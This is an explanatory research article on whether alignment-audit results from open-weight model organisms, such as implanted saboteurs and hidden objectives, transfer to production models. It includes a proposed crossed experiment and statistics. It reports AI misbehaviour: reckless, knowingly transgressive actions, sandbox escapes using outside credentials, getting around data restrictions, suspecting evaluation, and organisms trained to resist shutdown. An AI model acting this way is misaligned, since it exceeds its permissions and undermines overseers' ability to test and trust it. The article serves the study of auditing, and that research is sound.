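- In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than other developers' models. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and interpretability tools indicated that it was aware the actions were transgressive.
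- In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on the automated behavioural audit.
- In September, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The same rating appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later.

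Anthropic had tested parts of this process on organisms built from Claude. But the organism used to test the investigator agent was built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Anthropic then used the agent on Claude Opus 4, a newer and more capable model. The saboteur experiment used Sonnet 4.5, and every model in the list is newer. So even a developer with full access to its own models has to assume that results transfer from one model to the next.

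Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this step part of a larger argument that it is "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One supporting claim draws on experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. On that basis alone, the company calls such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Another claim relies on the alignment assessment of the models themselves. One limitation the company lists is that relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

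In these audits, the evaluators may also be too similar to the target. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators in the Opus 4.8 audit came largely from the target's own model family, so they may have agreed because they shared assumptions. Open testbeds don't measure this effect. AuditBench, for example, uses a Claude investigator on Llama organisms, so its scores can't show what happens when a model audits a close relative. Testing by another company helps, as when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment evaluations on each other's public models in June and July 2025.

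### What else differs from an open testbed

A released model comes without an answer key, so nobody can count what an audit missed. Suppose there is a probability p that a model has a particular serious problem, and a probability d that the audit would find the problem if it existed. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a problem after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

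The table shows this for a hypothetical p of 10%. The second detection rate is roughly that of AuditBench's best tool, and the third is roughly the average across its tools on the hardest organisms.

| Chance that the audit would find the problem | Chance of a problem after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 22% | 8.0% |

A clean result can therefore provide strong reassurance or almost none, depending on d. Researchers can measure d only on model organisms. Applying that figure to a production model assumes rate transfer, which the experiments on open models support less than any other kind of transfer.

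Incidents can reveal some of what tests have missed. Anthropic raised its risk rating in September because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, although it had reported its best behavioural audit scores weeks earlier. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases less severe, with minimal real-world impact. They happened partly on real websites, so an audit that simulates its tools might not bring out the same behaviour. But incidents are a very incomplete record of what tests miss, because they show only problems that someone noticed.

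The model may also recognise the audit. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The drop from 39% may be a real improvement, or it may be partly due to this suspicion.

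Most open-weight organisms don't pose this problem, because their training gives them no reason to behave differently during an audit. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to recognise audits either, which they list as a limitation.

Choosing a reference model is also harder for a production model. An AuditBench organism differs from Llama 3.3 70B only by its added training, so most of what model diffing finds should relate to the implanted behaviour or its concealment. A production model differs from its pretrained version in nearly everything it learned about being an assistant. The developer can compare it with an earlier release instead, but that comparison would miss any problem the two share. Outsiders usually can't make a white-box comparison because they don't have the weights.

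The saboteur experiment shows how much the choice of reference model can matter. The two benign models behaved worse than the released Sonnet 4.5, so the agent's average scores didn't separate the benign models from two of the saboteurs. Compared with the released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out, and the automated audit would have succeeded without human help.

### Behaviours that were there from the start

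Problems in a production model could be harder to find than those in a model organism, because nobody deliberately implants them in a short final stage of training, and several tools work by detecting what a narrow fine-tune has changed. Treutlein and colleagues warn that even prefilling may work better on their saboteurs than on a realistic one, because of how they trained their saboteurs.

*Introspection Adapters* directly tests whether it matters if a behaviour was already in the model when the adapter was trained. Without an adapter, neither of the two AuditBench organisms tested described its behaviour under direct questioning or red-teaming. With an adapter, they reported their behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers added the behaviours after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviours were present throughout that training.

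The method therefore lost more than half of its success on the same base model and the same behaviours, so a change of model family did not cause the drop. The rates still stayed above zero, which is encouraging. An adapter could have learned to treat anything present throughout its training as normal, and the researchers were surprised that it didn't do so completely. They had trained these adapters on only two categories of organisms and left out the final preference stage, so a fully trained adapter might do better.

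A rate of 8 to 10% would be hard to use on a production model, because the adapter also reports behaviours that the model doesn't have. The auditor would have no answer key to pick out the true reports, and would have to test each claim separately.

The test may also be easier than the real problem. Although the two behaviours were already in the model the adapter was applied to, they were narrow additions to a finished chat model. A tendency that developed gradually over a production model's training could be more closely tied to the rest of its behaviour.

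### Choosing tools and trusting audits

Sheshadri and colleagues argue that their Llama organism is a useful testbed because its behaviour resembles a known problem in frontier models, which also learn to exploit errors in their reward models. They add that methods from the original auditing game later informed production audits. Open organisms also let many teams test a tool on the same known behaviour, which outsiders can't do on a closed model. If a tool can't find a narrow behaviour recently added to an open-weight model, there is little reason to rely on it for a harder case.

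Open organisms are therefore useful for screening tools, but screening on them can reject a tool that works on other models. On the final Llama copy of the hidden-objective organism, sampling from roles other than the assistant revealed almost nothing, so a team that used only this organism would have dropped the technique. Yet the technique sometimes revealed the objective in the Claude original, and a form of it got one of the Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs to state its intent openly. The saboteurs had no concealment training, so this doesn't prove that Claude is easier to audit. Still, failure on one heavily trained organism is a poor reason to discard a technique that is easy to run.

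The case for using the same results to judge a frontier audit is much weaker. Anthropic warns that the behaviours implanted in its own test models may not be representative of those in real models. Results from open organisms share that problem and also come from a different base model. The paper on the original game similarly cautions against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams, and says that one small part of the training data is unlikely to explain a real model's problem. Auditors can use a success rate from Llama to help choose which tools to try on Claude, but they can't use it as the value of d for an audit of Claude.

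Results on open-weight organisms apply more directly to a closed model when a customer fine-tunes it through the company's API. The company has the original weights, and the customer's training is a recent and fairly narrow change, much like the training of an open-weight organism. *Introspection Adapters* tested a fine-tuning attack of this kind with nine models trained to answer encrypted harmful requests in the same code. Some of the training data was harmless and the rest was encrypted, so inspecting the data might not have revealed the attack.

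The researchers asked each model about itself with the adapter attached, then used a language model to reduce the answers to five likely behaviours. The list included the correct behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and the method succeeded at least once on seven of the nine models. The models' answers described complying with harmful requests but never mentioned the code. To use the method, a company would have to train an adapter for its own base model. It could then plant its own attacks to measure how often the adapter detects them.

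## How can the effect of the base model be measured?

To measure how much audit results depend on the base model, researchers would have to put the same behaviours into several base models, audit them all with the same tools and keep everything else as equal as possible. A company that plants attacks only in its own model learns how well its tools work on that model, but not how much the result depends on the model.

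### A crossed experiment

A crossed experiment would test every combination of base model, training recipe, behaviour and tool. Six bases from different developers, four recipes and four behaviours make 96 organisms. Auditing each organism eight times with each of six tools would take 4,608 audits, fewer than half as many as AuditBench ran. Every base gets the same behaviours, so no base can look easier to audit just because it was given behaviours that are easier to find.

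The training recipes should differ a lot, because changing the recipe can affect a score as much as changing the base. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks vary the training objective and the data mix as well as the base. They also suggest including students of DPO-trained teachers, which are hard to interpret and take far fewer resources to make than organisms with the behaviour built into an original training stage.

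The organisms also need similar expression rates on every base model. Szablewski and colleagues matched these rates but did not test several rates for the same behaviour. They suggest doing so to show how much a stronger behaviour helps each tool. Researchers could then correct for the small mismatches that remain.

Researchers have to rebuild and retune each tool for each base with equal effort, trying the same number of settings on the same number of practice organisms, none of which appear in the final test. Prompting tools also need tuning because, although they have no layer or threshold to set, the success of a prefill can depend heavily on its wording. A team that tries nine steering strengths on a base should also try about nine prefills.

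Finally, the researchers should hold out one of the six model families. They develop the tools and the tuning procedure on the other five, write down which tool they expect to do best on the sixth, and then audit the sixth. They may retune the tools on it, but only by the procedure they have already fixed. They should hold out a whole family because two Qwen models probably have more in common than a Qwen model and a Llama model. Repeating this with each family in turn gives six tests of the prediction.

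The investigator agent should stay the same throughout and must be able to tell organisms apart. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang and colleagues compared five open models with GPT-5 as auditors of three organisms. Gemma 4 31B came closest to GPT-5's scores. Llama 3.3 70B gave all three organisms the same score, and an investigator that did this would make all tools and base models look equally good.

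### Separating the tool from the base

A simple model of the results splits each success rate into four parts:

p = μ + a(tool) + b(base) + c(tool, base).

Here μ is the average over all tools and bases. The tool term a measures how much better or worse than average a tool does across bases, and the base term b measures how easy a base is to audit in general. The interaction c is whatever remains, such as a tool doing unusually well on one base. If b varies a lot, rates don't transfer between bases. If c is large compared with the differences in a, rankings may not transfer either.

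In this invented example, the numbers are percentages of successful audits:

| | Base X | Base Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 52 | 38 | 45 |
| Tool B | 46 | 44 | 45 |
| Average | 49 | 41 | 45 |

The two tools are equally good on average, so both have a tool term of 0. Base X is 4 points easier than average and base Y is 4 points harder. Without an interaction, tool A would score 49 on base X. It scores 52, so its interaction there is +3, and tool B's is −3. The interaction accounts for all of tool A's 6-point lead on base X and its 6-point deficit on base Y.

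Someone who has audited only base X can't discover this. The lead they see is

[a(A) − a(B)] + [c(A, X) − c(B, X)],

and every further audit on base X measures the same sum more precisely without separating its two halves. They would need results from at least one more base to separate them at all.

Analysts often fit this kind of model to log-odds instead of percentages, and the choice can affect whether they find an interaction. Suppose tool A succeeds in 60% of audits and tool B in 50%, so A's odds of success are 1.5 times B's. If the same ratio holds on a harder base model where B succeeds only 10% of the time, A will succeed about 14% of the time. A's lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 4, which is an interaction in percentages but not in log-odds. If the ranking of the tools reverses, there is an interaction on either scale.

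The full experiment needs similar terms for recipes, behaviours, and the combination of each with the base. The combination of recipe and base is particularly important because the same training may harm one base more than another.

### How far can we trust a lead on one base?

Suppose one tool beats another by 6 points on a single base, with 896 audits per tool. This is the number of audits each tool had in AuditBench, and the introspection adapter had a lead of this size in its own test there. If the audits are independent and both tools succeed about half the time, the standard error of the lead is

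s = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 896) ≈ 2.4 points.

A lead of 6 points is about two and a half times that, so the leading tool is almost certainly better on this base model. We want to know whether it will also be better on a new one.

Assume that the true lead varies from base to base along a bell curve with a standard deviation of t. The average observed lead over K bases then estimates the overall lead with a variance of (t² + s²)/K. A new base adds its own variance of t², so the variance of the prediction is

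V = t²(1 + 1/K) + s²/K.

If we start with no opinion about the overall lead, the probability that the lead keeps its sign on the new base is the share of a standard normal distribution below 6/√V. With t = 10 points and one base, V is about 206 and √V is about 14.3, so the probability is 0.66. If the average lead is still 6 points after five bases, √V falls to 11.0 and the probability rises to 0.71.

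Nobody knows the true value of t for auditing tools, so 10 is only an assumption. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Variation between bases (t) | Tested on one base | Tested on five bases | Tested on very many bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.95 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| 5 points | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 10 points | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 20 points | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

More audits on the same base hardly help. With t = 10, even an unlimited number would leave the probability at 0.66, because nearly all of V comes from the variation between bases. Spreading the original 896 audits per tool over five bases would raise the probability to 0.70, but would require building the extra organisms.

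The probability can't go much above 0.73 for t = 10, however many bases the researchers test, because even when they know the average lead very well, a new base may still be an exception. A tool with a lead of 20 points would be a much safer choice.

The standard error of 2.4 points is also optimistic. AuditBench's 896 audits per tool are 16 repeats on each of 56 organisms, and one tool may have a large lead on some organisms and none on others. If the results for the same organism have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

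1 + (16 − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.3, this is 5.5, so s rises from 2.4 to about 5.5 points. The probability that the leading tool is really better on the tested base then falls from 99% to 86%. The prediction for a new base barely changes, because s was not its main source of uncertainty.

Repeats on the same organism are still useful because a single audit can be very unreliable. Wang and colleagues ran one tool five times on each of two Pando organisms, which follow hidden rules to decide whether to buy a car. The agent found the first organism's one-step rule every time. The second organism had a more complex rule, and the agent guessed a different rule in nearly every run. Its guesses predicted between 47% and 87% of that organism's decisions.

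### Estimating the variation between bases

Researchers have to estimate t from the spread of leads across bases. Suppose the leads on five bases are 14, −3, 9, 1 and 9 points. Their average is 6 and their variance is 47. Some of that variance is sampling error, so the estimate is

t² = 47 − 2.4² ≈ 41,

or t ≈ 6.4 points. With this value, the leading tool has a probability of about 0.80 of also leading on a sixth base.

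Five bases give only a rough estimate of t, though. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 20 points, so the probability for the sixth base could be anywhere between 0.61 and 0.94. One base gives no estimate of t. With two, the upper end of the interval is more than 30 times the estimate, so a second base can show that a ranking sometimes reverses but not how often.

The researchers can estimate t more precisely from the same bases by combining all the tools, if the leads vary by a similar amount in each pair. Six tools make 15 pairs, but the pairs share tools, so they give much less information than 15 separate experiments would. White-box tools may also vary more between bases than prompting tools do, in which case each group needs its own t.

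### When the same recipe damages one base more than another

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the implanted behaviour. If the same recipe damages a Qwen model but not a Llama model, their audit scores may differ for that reason, and a team might conclude that its tools don't work on Qwen.

Wang and colleagues propose comparing every organism with its own base model. Except for the check on the behaviour itself, each check gives an organism a score of 1 if it is as good as its base or if a judge can't distinguish the two.

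| What the researchers check | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Implanted behaviour | How often it appears on relevant prompts, and on the same kind of prompt without the trigger |
| General knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, divided by the base's accuracy |
| Conversation | Score on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that a language model grades, divided by the base's score |
| Written reasoning | 2(1 − d), where d is how often a judge correctly tells the organism's maths solutions from the base's |
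| Activations | 1 minus the share of words decoded from the activation difference that relate to the behaviour |

A judge who is only guessing is right half the time, so d = 0.5 gives a score of 100%. The judge was right about 77% of the time for the published Pando organisms, which gives the score of 46.7%.

*your model organisms might be fried*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests also checking how coherent a model's preferences are. More capable ordinary models tend to have more coherent preferences, but the post reports that most of the organisms tested had much less coherent preferences than their base models.

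A different training method can avoid some of this damage. Other researchers had built the Pando organisms on Gemma 2 2B with supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train the rules from 80 of them into the same base. The conversation score rose from about 86% to 94% of the base's, and the written reasoning score from 47% to about 88%. Both versions followed their rules about equally well, so comparing expression rates alone would have missed the difference.

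Undoing the damage also helped one auditing tool, the logit lens, which improved most on the organisms that regained the most knowledge and conversational ability. The four damage scores explained 25% of the variation in that improvement, on top of what rule complexity explained. Of the eight other methods the researchers compared, only a circuit-tracing tool showed a significant link, and that link depended on a few individual organisms.

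### Why the 0.76 correlation needs care

Among the 19 OLMo organisms, the logit lens also tended to work better on those with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This is surprising, because we might expect a badly damaged organism to be easier to audit.

The correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.92. It also holds only when the logit lens is applied to the organism's own activations, and drops to 0.16 when the lens is applied to the difference between those activations and the base model's. For activation oracles, the correlation is −0.31 on the organism's own activations and −0.08 on the difference, and neither value is clearly different from zero.

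Most of the link between retained knowledge and logit-lens readability seems to come from the training method. The DPO organisms usually kept more general knowledge than the organisms trained with supervised fine-tuning, and they were also easier to read with the logit lens. A randomly chosen DPO organism had a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen supervised one on knowledge and a 96% chance on the logit lens. The DPO organisms may have been easier to read because they lost less knowledge, but DPO could also have made them more readable for some other reason.

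The Pando organisms show how easily such a correlation can mislead. Across the original 80, tools found the hidden rule more often in organisms with higher knowledge and conversation scores. But the same was true of an agent that saw only ten example decisions and never interacted with the organism, so the organism's general ability couldn't have affected its success. The explanation was the rule itself. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training a model to follow them does less damage. Once Wang and colleagues adjusted for how simple each rule really was, no significant correlation remained. (The improvement after retraining doesn't have this problem, because each rule was the same before and after.)

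A comparison between bases could include the same kind of control, an auditor that sees only a fixed set of example answers. If a white-box tool's advantage on one base is no larger than this auditor's, the tool probably isn't the cause.

Damage doesn't always make audits harder, either. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending low doses for Asian patients. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to look for words related to the bias. On the race-bias organisms, the lens found more of these words when the model had kept more of its medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). On the gender-bias and age-bias organisms, it found fewer when the model had stayed better at conversation (correlations of −0.40 and −0.49). Researchers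 therefore can't correct an audit score by adding a fixed amount for each point of damage.

The main question about base models is whether the same recipe damages some more than others. We can't answer it with these three sets of organisms, because one uses Gemma, one OLMo and one Llama, and each set has its own behaviours.

### Merging an organism back towards its base

To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues average the weights of the trained organism with those of its base:

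W(q) = (1 − q)W + qW′.

At q = 1 this is the organism, and at q = 0 it is the base. When the organism is a low-rank adapter, W′ = W + BA, so the formula becomes

W(q) = W + qBA.

The researchers only have to scale the adapter, which needs no further training.

The researchers hoped that lowering q would reduce the damage faster than the behaviour, and to some extent it did. In one organism with the age bias, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's as q decreased. The bias remained about as frequent down to q = 0.8 but fell below the researchers' threshold at 0.6. On average, merged organisms scored only 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than other DPO organisms, which already scored 96 to 98 on a scale where 100 means no damage.

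In a crossed experiment, merging could also be used to match expression rates across bases. A team could train a strong version of a behaviour into every base and then lower q on each one until the rates match. This would take less compute than retraining each organism several times. Nobody seems to have tried it across bases, and the behaviour can disappear suddenly as q falls, so the team would have to measure the rate at several values of q.

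### Training data written by another model

Much of the training data for model organisms comes from a model other than the one being trained. Claude wrote AuditBench's example conversations, for instance, and its style may differ more from one base model's style than from another's. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested how such data affects a model's abilities.

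The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to care about animal welfare in one experiment and to argue against being shut down in another. They kept the prompts and first drafts the same but had different models rewrite the drafts to make the reasons more explicit. They then tested each trained model on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

| Who rewrote the training answers | GPQA, animal welfare | GPQA, self-preservation |
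|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B itself | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1–60.4% | 57.1–60.4% |

The untrained model scored about 73 to 74%. Rewrites from the larger Qwen model preserved the score about as well as the model's own rewrites, so the writer's ability doesn't explain the loss. The loss was greater when the text was less probable under the student model, but the researchers caution that they didn't vary the text's probability separately from the writer's identity.

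Their results also show that MMLU alone may be a poor test for damage. On 400 MMLU questions, they found no clear difference between models trained on their own rewrites and models trained on another model's. Teams that use Wang and colleagues' checks should probably add a harder reasoning test.

A larger experiment with Qwen3-32B suggests that adding some of the model's own answers to the training data can preserve its capabilities. De la Fuente and Conmy used about 10,000 answers in which Claude Opus applies a philosophy of impermanence. Training on these answers makes Qwen less likely to misbehave to protect itself, but training on them alone lowered its GPQA score from about 70% to 48%. When the researchers mixed in about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts, the score was 68.7%, and Qwen misbehaved in 4% of the test scenarios, compared with 40 to 46% without the training.

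The results depended on who wrote the extra answers and when the model was trained on them. Training on Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts gave a GPQA score of only 38.9%. Training on Qwen's answers after the other training, instead of during it, restored the GPQA score, but misbehaviour rose again to 41%. A similar reversal in a model organism would mean losing the implanted behaviour.

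Wang and colleagues advise against mixing general chat data into an organism's training, which seems to contradict this. In all six of their comparisons, adding chat data made the organism's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the base's. But the chat data came from public collections that Llama 3.1 8B had not written, and the organisms picked up habits from it, such as using bullet points. Both results are consistent with the view that a base should be trained on its own answers.

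De la Fuente and Conmy trained only Qwen models, so their results don't show whether Claude's writing harms Qwen more than Llama. If it does, there is no perfect way to give two bases the same training. Identical text may be less like one base's own writing than the other's, while text written by each base will differ in content. Researchers could run part of the crossed experiment with both kinds of text. If the gap between two bases shrinks when each learns from its own writing, unequal damage probably explains some of the gap.

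Researchers could also add the damage scores to the statistical model. The base term would then estimate how the bases would differ if the training had damaged them equally, which is useful for understanding a tool. A team that plans to use the same recipe on a new base also needs the unadjusted result.

### What a paper should report

Szablewski and colleagues want matched and published expression rates to be the minimum standard for comparing organisms. A reader who wants to judge whether a result depends on the base needs more than that:

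- The exact base model and the version of the organism's weights, since developers sometimes correct released organisms, as AuditBench's did.
- The training recipe, including who wrote the data, how many examples each base needed and how many attempts failed.
- The expression rate on relevant and unrelated prompts, for both the organism and the unmodified base.
- General knowledge, difficult reasoning and conversation, compared with the base.
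- The layer, strength and wording used for each tool, and how many alternatives the team tried on each base.
- Whether the auditor could compare the organism with its base. Szablewski and colleagues found that activation oracles did about equally well on all their Italian food recipes without this comparison, but very unequally with it.
- The success rate for every combination of tool, base and recipe, with error bars that allow for repeated audits of the same organism.
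- For studies with several bases, an estimate of t with its uncertainty, and the result on a held-out family.

Failed organisms are especially easy to leave out. The paper can exclude them from the average, as long as it shows which combinations of base model and behaviour are missing.

Good scores on the damage checks don't guarantee a realistic organism. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers could end up optimising for the checks, which are only rough proxies for realism.

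### What the experiment would cost

Producing 96 usable organisms would take about 260 training runs if runs succeed as often as they did in Wang and colleagues' medical experiment. They trained 288 models with various settings, and only 105 showed the bias often enough without also showing it on the wrong patients. An earlier study of emergent misalignment fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in 20 to 75 minutes each on one GPU, so the 260 runs would use very roughly 90 to 330 GPU-hours. Base models with 70 billion parameters would need several times as many GPU-hours.

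Running 4,608 audits is also feasible. With Gemma 4 31B as the investigator, one audit of a medical organism took about five minutes. At that speed, all the audits would take 384 hours if run one after another, or about two days on eight machines.

The white-box tools could need more compute than either. Training an activation oracle takes 10 to 90 GPU-hours, depending on the size of the base model, so training one for each of six bases would take 60 to 540. Introspection adapters need around 270 training organisms per base, or 1,620 for six bases, which is about 17 times as many as the experiment would audit. A first study could leave out introspection adapters and compare prompting, the logit lens, steering and activation oracles.

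Researchers can also save money by not testing every combination. If each behaviour appears with only two of the four recipes on each base, in a balanced pattern, 48 organisms are enough. Researchers could still estimate how tools interact with bases, but they would learn less about whether that interaction changes with the recipe.

Since repeated audits add so little to a prediction for a new base, a first test could use the existing Qwen copies of AuditBench's organisms with few repeats. Running the eight configurations that need no new interpretability tools four times on each of the 56 copies would take 1,792 audits, instead of 7,168 with the original 16 repeats. The standard error of one configuration's lead over another would be about 5 points, if the audits are independent. That is too large to tell which of two close configurations is better on Qwen, but small enough to detect a reversal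 of 15 or 20 points.
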